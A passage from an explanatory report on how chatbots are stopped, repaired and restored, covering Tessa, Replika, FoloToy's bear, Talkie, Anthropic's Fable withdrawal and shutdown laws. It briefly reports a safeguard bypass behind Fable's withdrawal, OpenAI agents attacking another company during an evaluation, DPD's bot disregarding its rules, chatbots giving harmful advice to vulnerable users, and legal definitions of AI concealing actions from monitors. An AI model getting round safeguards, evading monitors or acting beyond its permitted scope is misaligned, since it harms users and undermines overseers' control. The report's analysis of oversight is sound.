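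| May 2023 | The helpline closed |
| 29 May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa's weight-loss advice |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA took Tessa down |

Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, says NEDA withdrew the chatbot less than a week after announcing its plan to replace the helpline staff. That is consistent with the first public report of the plan, on 24 May, but the staff had known about it for two months.

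Tessa told Maxwell that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA stopped Tessa fairly quickly, within 24 hours of receiving the screenshots. But the helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, was no longer there to take over. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, and it had told people in crisis to contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line. None of these replaced talking with the helpline's volunteers, many of whom had recovered from an eating disorder themselves.

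Tessa had not replaced that either. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led its development, described it as a tool for teaching strategies about eating and body image rather than "a listening ear". Tessa was a weak substitute for the helpline, so users probably lost more when the helpline closed than when Tessa was shut down. NEDA later said the two decisions were separate and that it never meant Tessa to offer the same human connection. Nobody seems to have counted the people who went without help.

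Reopening the helpline would have only partly solved the problem, because it had been unable to respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some messages waited 6 to 11 days. One volunteer asked why NEDA couldn't run both services, with the bot directing urgent cases to a crisis line. If NEDA had kept the helpline open for Tessa's first few months, it would at least have had a backup.

Returning Tessa to its original scripts was another possibility. In a small trial, students who used the scripted version became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group did. But scripts used as a fallback also need testing, because in another study Tessa congratulated a user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal.

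NEDA said an updated version of Tessa would be available soon, but Do and colleagues list Tessa among the services that companies withdrew or terminated, so it may never have returned.

### Losing a companion

Replika is an app whose users create an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to flirt began answering "let's change the subject".

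*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after this partial stop. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing terms from a mental-health dictionary rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Negativity increased much more than in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so seasonal variation and routine complaints about updates are unlikely explanations. But the dictionary is a crude measure. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, although 32 of those linked it to changes in Replika.

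Seven weeks after the removal, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. The table gives their average mourning scores out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
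| The companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option helped when the companion had changed, but users still expected to mourn far more than if nothing had happened. When the companion had not changed, users expected to mourn more if they had the option, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. Users were reacting to an imagined loss, and their reactions to a real one could be stronger or weaker.

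Do and colleagues collected 30 changes that disrupted relationships with AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Half were made for safety or legal reasons. For 19 of the changes, they examined 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language and a statistical model to adjust for trends in communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a typical change. For several measures, the reaction was worse when the change removed something that sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help.

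These results do not show how an average user responds, because people who are upset have more reason to post and the researchers included most partial changes only if users had reacted badly. They are better evidence that a partial stop can be a serious loss. In all five cases where a company restricted what users could discuss, the restriction affected the relationship even though the bot stayed online, and none of the five companies gave adequate notice.

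Users also become attached to general assistants. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X, from 381 accounts, that used a hashtag protesting the removal. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 13% described depending on the model for work or other tasks. These figures are not estimates for all ChatGPT users, because everyone in the sample had joined the discussion. A study summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compared GPT-4o's removal with Replika's change and found that Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss.

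The possibility of a return can prolong distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from five Reddit communities and found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. In De Freitas's experiment, by contrast, the company told users plainly that they could go back, which may explain why Replika's restore option was beneficial. Uncertain hope probably keeps people trying, so a company should not hint at a return it may never offer.

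A company should immediately turn off a companion chatbot that is encouraging self-harm, but it can withdraw one gradually when the danger is less immediate. Character.AI, for example, first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then removed their access to open-ended conversations.

### What the fallback has to provide

The company can run a drill to estimate the staff capacity it needs for a shutdown. If 1% of customers lose the bot for an hour and 12 of them ask for staff, a full shutdown at the same time of day would lead about 1,200 to ask. If staff cannot handle that many, the company can offer callbacks and give scripted answers to the most common questions.

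The notice should say what is off, what still works and which earlier answers may be wrong. It might read: "Our assistant is off because it gave wrong answers about refunds today. Parcel tracking still works. Please check any refund advice with us before you act on it. We will post an update at 5 p.m." A companion app should also say whether users' conversations are safe and whether the company expects the companion to return. Inflection, which made the companion Pi, gave users a tool to export their conversations when it changed its business. A company could have such a tool ready in advance, since an emergency may leave no time to warn users.

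O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers first notify customers whose own services affect safety, such as mental-health apps, and explain their options for a replacement. A public announcement and an email may be enough for individual subscribers.

Users in urgent situations need to be able to reach a person without relying on software to interpret what they write. A permanent button for immediate help is safer than a script that searches for words such as "suicide". Someone also has to be available to answer at any hour. Even a staffed service can be too slow for someone in danger, as with NEDA's waits of 6 to 11 days.

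### Repairing what the bot has already done

A shutdown prevents new bad replies, but customers still have the old ones and may have made plans based on them. The chatbot's operator should first save the logs before they expire. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's false refund advice 89 days after Jake Moffatt received it. If the airline had kept logs for only 30 days, the conversation would already have been deleted. The operator should suspend deletion of logs from the period of the fault, restrict access to the copies, and delete them when the repair is complete.

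Staff then have to find the affected customers. Suppose the bot held 20,000 conversations during the fault, and a search for the false refund rule finds 150 that contain it. Staff can check the search by reading 300 random conversations from the rest. If none contains the rule, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the rest do, but that could still be nearly 200 customers. Sampling only from conversations that mention refunds is better. If 1,000 of the remaining conversations do, and a random 300 of those are free of the rule, the limit falls to about ten customers.

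The company can write to customers it can identify and attach a correction to the false answer in their chat history. For anonymous users, it can put a notice in the chat window and on the web page about refunds. If the bot gave dangerous health advice, a correction inside the service would be safer than an email, which could reveal a user's illness to her family. WHYY describes an 11-year-old who contacted NEDA's helpline because she was terrified to tell her parents about her eating disorder.

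If the bot promised a benefit that customers reasonably relied on, the company should normally provide it. Honouring 150 refunds of £30 costs £4,500, and disputing them could easily cost more. An offer of a car for one dollar is different because no buyer could have believed it. Staff need to search separately for customers whom the bot wrongly refused, who are easier to overlook because they have no promise to show and many will have accepted the refusal.

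If a bot posts in public, the company should save a copy of each bad reply, delete the original and publish a correction of any false claim about a person or group. Deleting a reply does not remove screenshots that people have already taken.

### When may the chatbot return?

Complaints about the bot's replies will probably fall while it is off, even if nobody has repaired it. Engineers therefore have to reproduce the fault on a private copy of the faulty version. Suppose they run the failing conversation 50 times and get 15 bad replies, a failure rate of 30%. After the repair, they run it ten more times and get no bad replies. An unrepaired bot would pass that test only about 3% of the time. A rarer fault needs more clean runs, so engineers have to measure the failure rate before the repair to know how many runs are enough.

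They should also vary the wording of the failing conversations, because a repair may block one sentence without fixing the cause. This may have happened with Tessa. Cass says it dealt with a bad generated answer "right away" in early 2023, yet a few months later Tessa gave Maxwell weight-loss advice. Once the repair passes, the failing conversations and their variations should become permanent tests, along with ordinary questions to check that the bot still answers them.

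O'Brien and colleagues call for a formal process to authorise a return, ideally with outside testers. They also call for a review of why the original precautions failed. If no reliable repair exists, they recommend other plans, including permanent withdrawal. A parcel firm may not need an auditor, but someone other than the engineer who made the repair should approve it.

The bot can then return to a small share of users. Suppose it normally has 10,000 conversations a day and the fault affected 1% of them. If 10% of users get it back, reviewers will have about 1,000 conversations to check on the first day. The company could stop the bot again if reviewers confirm five or more bad replies. If the fault still affects 1% of conversations, this trigger has a 97% chance of catching it. If the rate has fallen to 0.1%, the trigger will stop a healthy bot less than once in 250 trials. The company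 has to set the trigger before the trial, because anyone eager to reopen the service can explain away five failures afterwards.

Companion chatbots are harder to bring back because a successful repair may change their personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found reports of personality drift in about 22% of discussions about models, even when the version hasn't changed. The company should tell users what it changed and when each group will regain access.

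### What companies have disclosed

| Condition for return | Public record |
|---|---|
| Cause reproduced | xAI named the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, and Anthropic explained its three bugs. DPD mentioned only an error after an update |
| Failing conversations rerun | None of these companies published before-and-after failure rates. Reuters retested Grok's image restrictions and still obtained sexualised pictures |
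| New test added | OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, and Anthropic planned continuous tests of its live systems |
| Small share of users first | OpenAI said it would offer some new models to volunteers first |
| Trigger for stopping again | None of these companies published a number |

Most of these accounts come from the company that caused the problem, and a promise to test a chatbot does not show that it passed. Information about earlier repairs can also be unavailable. Cass declined to describe the early 2023 incident, citing the user's privacy, and NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which incident Cass meant.

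A lack of new complaints is also weak evidence that a repair worked, since a bot can have hundreds of bad conversations before a complaint reaches someone who can act. A company could give better evidence without revealing any customer's messages. It could publish how often the fault occurred before and after the repair, how many test runs it made, and who checked the replies. It could also let an outside group repeat the test on the live service.

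## Who else can stop a chatbot, and what does the law require?

Outside testers can show that a chatbot is still faulty but can't turn it off, while some other outsiders can. Most chatbots run on another company's model and servers, and many reach their users through an app store, so any of these companies can withdraw its service. A regulator or court can also order an operator to stop. Each of these outsiders controls only part of the service, so the rest often keeps running after one of them acts.

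| Outsider | What it can cut off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The operator's access to the model | Scripts, stored replies, or the same bot on another supplier's model |
| Cloud company | The servers that run the chatbot | A copy on another company's servers |
| App store or shop | New downloads or sales | Installed apps, toys already sold, the website |
| Regulator or court | The operator's right to offer the service | The service in other countries, or all of it if the operator disobeys |

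### OpenAI and FoloToy

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told the group's testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes. The bear's maker, FoloToy, was using OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its toys off sale while it reviewed them.

These toys send the child's words over the internet to a model, so suspending the manufacturer's access to the model also affects toys already sold. But the model's provider can't stop the manufacturer from switching to another supplier.

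Providers are also badly placed to notice many faults. OpenAI can look for sexual content across all its customers' traffic, but it doesn't know an airline's refund rules.

### Talkie: removed from one shop

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax with about 11 million monthly users. Kasanmascheff, in *Apple Pulls MiniMax' Talkie App From App Store*, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Australia's ABC News gave Apple evidence of abusive conversations with children before publishing their investigation on 24 November. According to tracking data cited in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), the app had already disappeared from all 51 of its national App Stores on 17–18 November. Apple gave sexual content as its reason but, according to Mint's *What is Talkie?*,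 did not say whether minors were involved.

Faisal reports that copies of the app already installed on phones kept working, while Kasanmascheff calls this unclear. Faisal is probably right, because removing an app from a store normally blocks new downloads without deleting installed copies.

Talkie remained on Google Play, where Google told ABC that only verified adults in Australia could use it. Talkie also had a website, which blocked visitors from Australia and Britain after the investigation appeared. Apple's removal of the app alone would not have stopped a 12-year-old in Brisbane, who had first used Talkie on a friend's phone, then on computers at home and at school, and kept finding ways around the filter her mother set up.

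Her mother found the messages on New Year's Eve 2024, more than 22 months before Apple acted. In one, a character insulted the girl, then apologised and became possessive when she said she was crying. Mint reports that MiniMax's engineering instructions told characters to stay "close, protective, and possessive", so the company may not have considered possessiveness a fault. An operator is unlikely to stop a bot for behaving as designed, so in such cases someone else has to stop it.

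Apple had acted against MiniMax before. Kasanmascheff says Apple took down a separate Talkie app in December 2024 over objectionable user-generated content. Chen's *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store* probably describes the same removal, but gives only unspecified "technical reasons". MiniMax still had an app in Apple's stores two years later.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator can sometimes get a company to partly shut off its chatbot just by asking questions. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required several companies that run companion apps to explain how they protected children. Afterwards, Character.AI removed the chat function for users under 18, and Chub AI blocked Australians. Chai limited free chat to paying subscribers, a weaker measure because a child may be able to pay.

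If a foreign operator ignores a regulator, the regulator can turn to the app stores. eSafety did this with OmeTV, a video-chat app with no AI companion, after adults had used it to groom children. eSafety sent a formal warning to the app's Portuguese operator and reminded Apple and Google of their own legal duties. Apple and Google then removed OmeTV from their Australian stores.

Regulators and courts can act without a law specific to AI. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Replika. Perez found that 28 of 41 court-ordered stops rested on public law, such as administrative or human-rights law, and the other 13 on private claims. The most abrupt stop on record relied on American export law.

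### Claude Fable 5: withdrawn from everyone in an evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but Fable had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and Mythos from all foreign nationals.

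The times below are Eastern. Most come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The evening's last two entries come from a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's statement.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon showed officials a report on how it had got past Fable's safeguards |
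| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a written directive |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison could still use Fable |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's access ended |
| 26 June | The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos for selected organisations |
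| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable returned worldwide |

Axios reports that the White House sent the directive, while a US official told Bloomberg that it came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

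### Reasons and objections

The government's stated reason was national security. Sources told Axios that Amazon's method gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos. An administration official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none surpassed Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access.

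Anthropic replied that the directive gave no details of the threat. It said the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that if the government withdrew every model with such a weakness, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

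Katie Moussouris, a security executive, agreed that the response was out of proportion. But Anthropic had chosen to show her Amazon's report, so she was not neutral. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was more critical of Anthropic. Its *Who pulls the plug* (2026) argues that a company can't easily present a model as uniquely dangerous and then call the abilities exposed by a bypass commonplace. These positions are compatible if Amazon had reached only a small part of what the model could do, but a small bypass may also be a warning of larger ones.

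There is also some reason to doubt the government's motives. According to Mishcon de Reya, the defence secretary had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its AI be used for autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A federal judge found that the measures against the company appeared designed to punish it. The government never published the June directive or a specific security finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the directive.

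### Fast, but imprecise

Anthropic stopped Fable about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written directive. It let the 90-minute deadline pass, which suggests a telephone demand without details was not enough to make it act. Its executives were still arguing with the administration after learning the controls were coming, so talks may have taken more of the evening than the technical work.

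When Fable was shut down, Willison had a script sending it a greeting about once a minute. One reply arrived at 9:57:59, and the next request failed at 9:59:00, so the time he lost access is known to within about a minute. No public record gives even the hour of the shutdown for DPD, Tay or MyCity. A customer-service operator could use the same method to verify its own shutdowns.

The stop affected only the intended models, but it cut off Americans as well as the foreigners the order was aimed at, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. An operator that may need to switch off a bot for children, or for customers in one country, has to know who those users are before the emergency. Verifying everyone's age or nationality intrudes on their privacy, though, so an operator may reasonably prefer a less targeted switch.

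The eventual repair was much narrower. Perez reports that Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and the government then let Fable return. The public had no access to the model for a little over 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. The parties had not agreed in advance on rules for the model's return, so its return depended on negotiation.

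The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and customer complaints played no part. At least five other companies also called senior officials. These companies could reach people with the power to act, so they avoided the usual delay between a complaint and a decision. Jake Moffatt waited 89 days for Air Canada to admit its chatbot's error. Amazon's warning reached the right people sooner, but it wasn't necessarily sounder than Moffatt's.

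The case shows operators the risk of depending on one model. After the shutdown, software that requested Fable received an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. An operator that had already tested a substitute could have switched within minutes, but without one, its chatbot would have stopped answering customers. Mishcon de Reya notes that most contracts with AI providers allow suspension for regulatory reasons, and advises companies to check what remedies they would have.

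### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for a stop control. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define.

The Act's terms differ from those usually used for chatbots. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds its own customer-service bot on a rented model could be both.

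| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that the person overseeing it can stop it |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Keep monitoring the system after release |
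| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases |
| 79–83 | National authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |
| 93 | European Commission | Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

Perez identifies several weaknesses in the Act. No public authority can press the Article 14 button itself. The deployer decides whether there is reason to suspect a risk, but it usually can't inspect the model and depends on the provider's instructions. The deadline for reporting a death is ten days, and even the shortest deadline, for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, is two. A national authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct a system that breaks the rules. The Act specifies who must notify whom but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped,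 so a company could comply with the notification rules without ever establishing when its response gap ended.

None of the high-risk duties, including the Article 14 requirement for a stop control, apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

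Most customer-service bots won't need one even then. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include assessing job applicants, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Tracking a parcel or explaining a baggage rule is not on the list, and swearing would not have made DPD's bot high-risk. A bank's chatbot could fall under the high-risk rules if it assessed loan applicants' creditworthiness. The Act does require ordinary bots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

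The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to general-purpose models, the kind on which many chatbots run, regardless of the high-risk list. A company that disobeys can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a popular model could stop thousands of chatbots at once, including ones that were working well.

### American states

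Perez counts thirteen laws on companion chatbots passed by twelve US states in eighteen months. All thirteen laws require the operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid the bot from discouraging users who want a break. None requires the operator to end a dangerous conversation.

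California considered going further with the PAUSE Act, but the legislature did not enact it. After a second credible sign of a crisis within 72 hours, the bill would have paused a companion bot until a human moderator had read the exchange. It would also have barred the operator from describing the pause as a punishment. The bill risked cutting off a person in distress while they waited for a moderator, and it relied on the operator's own staff to decide what happened next.

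Two states have passed laws on reporting incidents with the most powerful models. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law gives that authority power to stop the model. The laws cover grave incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, so they would not apply to a chatbot that states a false refund rule.

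California law requires companies to cut off access to an AI system in one case, which concerns labelling. If a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the company that supplied it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the system.

Perez found no federal AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and audits but does not cover stopping a model.

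### China, Korea and Vietnam

China's rules deal more directly with a chatbot operator's everyday problems. Under measures from 2023, a company that discovers illegal content in its generative AI service must promptly stop producing and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. These rules serve censorship as well as safety, since China bans more kinds of content than most democracies do.

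Further Chinese rules for human-like companions took effect on 15 July 2026. An operator that finds a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Operators must also plan for the end of a service and notify users before it closes. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off human-like and customised agents in their apps, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages*. Like Replika's change in 2023, such a shutdown may protect some users while taking a companion away from others.

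Korea's informatisation law lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency because the power is spread across the whole government. The minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build a shutdown function, and an order to activate one achieves little if nobody has built it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

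Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, has the most complete division of responsibilities in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's labelling law, the two Chinese measures, the two Korean laws and Vietnam's law. Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's informatisation law address stopping a system in operation. The other four deal with a service, a licence or a breach of the rules. None of the seven fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may return.

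The proportion depends on how one counts. Perez counts thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots separately. Treating them as one entry would leave seven binding instruments out of 28, or 25% instead of 17.5%. The forty also include voluntary documents, which can't contain binding duties. The survey shows how little AI law covers stopping a system, but it leaves out general enforcement powers, which governments might also use. Neither Replika's partial stop nor Fable's withdrawal depended on any of the seven binding instruments.

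According to Perez, the policies of the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying or withholding a model, or pausing its development, but none provides for halting one already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more practical because it requires developers to describe how to roll back a system and turn off features, and how long each change takes to reach every place where the system runs. A parcel firm could usefully ask its chatbot supplier for the same information.

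### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require some companies to have a working off switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the draft of 13 July.

The bill covers a company only if it meets all these conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that contains such a system.
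- It makes that technology available to others, for instance as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the national cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from generating output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the model to restoring an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

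The emergency power applies after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

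The Secretary could then order any of the required measures, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Few of the laws in Perez's survey come this close to requiring a verified stop.

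A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

By early October, the bill was before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity with Moran as its only cosponsor, according to Perez. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

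### Would the bill have reached DPD?

It would not have. The table applies its tests to the incident of January 2024.

| Test in the bill | DPD's chatbot |
|---|---|
| $500 million a year in revenue from the technology | DPD's customers pay for deliveries, not for the chatbot |
| More than $100 million in computing power | Unknown, because DPD never named the model |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Swearing and a few poems |
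| Interference with a shutdown | None reported. By DPD's account, staff disabled the AI |
| Concealment from a monitor | None reported |
| Loss of control | Arguable only on a very broad reading |

The last test, loss of control, is the most loosely worded. DPD did not intend its bot to mock the company, and the bill's examples of lost control include a system "altering operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. A lawyer might argue that the bot did this when it agreed to disregard its rules. But the bot was doing what a customer had asked, and the bill's other examples are far more serious: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, subverting a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own model. Even if this test did cover the poem, DPD would still fail the revenue test.

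Air Canada's false refund advice would also fall below the damage threshold. At about US$600 a passenger, the value of Moffatt's award, about 167,000 passengers would have to be affected for damage to reach $100 million. A companion bot whose unintended behaviour led to nine deaths would fall below the threshold for deaths, and so would not qualify unless the incident met one of the other tests.

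The bill may miss the incidents that its sponsors cite in its favour. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to Fable's withdrawal and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But Fable's withdrawal followed a bypass demonstrated by Amazon's researchers, and the bill does not cover demonstrations in structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could claim the same exception, although the government could answer that the test ended when the agents attacked another company.

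The press release also quotes a supporter, Brad Carson, as saying the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. Under the draft, however, the government can issue an emergency order only after finding that an incident has occurred.

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

The best argument for a mandatory shutdown power is that governments already shut systems down without one. American officials had to use an export rule against Fable, which forced Anthropic to treat a suspected security fault as a question of nationality. A dedicated law could have let officials target the fault itself and required reasons, notice to users and an independent review. Anthropic objected more to the process than to the existence of such a power.

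Requiring companies to build a kill switch is easier to defend than letting the government use it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*) that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down a failing system. Even a well-meaning company may discover too late that its switch doesn't work, as xAI did with some of its restrictions on Grok's images. Mark Beall, another supporter of the bill, argues that companies with reliable controls will be able to sell AI for riskier uses. The press release cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement. The poll is weak evidence for this particular bill, because almost anyone would agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, and the difficult question is who may use it.

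The main argument against letting governments shut down chatbots is that officials can misuse the power. One person told Axios that Fable's withdrawal amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would dare defy the White House. A government could threaten to shut down a chatbot for contradicting its leaders and call the contradiction a security risk. Courts offer some protection, but an operator can lose its customers while it waits for a ruling.

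A mistaken order would also harm people who had no part in the dispute. Mishcon de Reya stresses that customers outside the United States can lose a model at a few hours' notice because of an American political quarrel. An outside switch is also another target for attackers. Perez warns that someone could impersonate an official and shut a service down, so the software would have to check the sender's identity and authority to give the order.

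Perez proposes limits on an emergency power over the companies that run AI infrastructure. An order would have to state its reasons, identify the activity to be stopped, expire after a short period unless officials justified it again, and set conditions for the system's return. Those affected could get a prompt review. The draft AI Kill Switch Act provides for review but sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for a system's return, so a company could regain or lose its service in private negotiations, much as Anthropic did.

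Such an emergency power would add little for ordinary customer-service bots. Operators can already turn off their own bots, and when they delay, it is usually because they don't know about the fault or haven't decided who should act. A modest duty to keep logs, test the switch and send complaints directly to the person on call would address those delays, although small companies might find it cheaper to drop their chatbots than to comply.

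An outside order would be more useful against an operator that knows about a harmful fault and leaves it in place than against one that acts quickly. New York kept its MyCity bot online for 22 months after journalists published a list of its illegal answers. An order could not have helped much with DPD, which acted within 58 hours.
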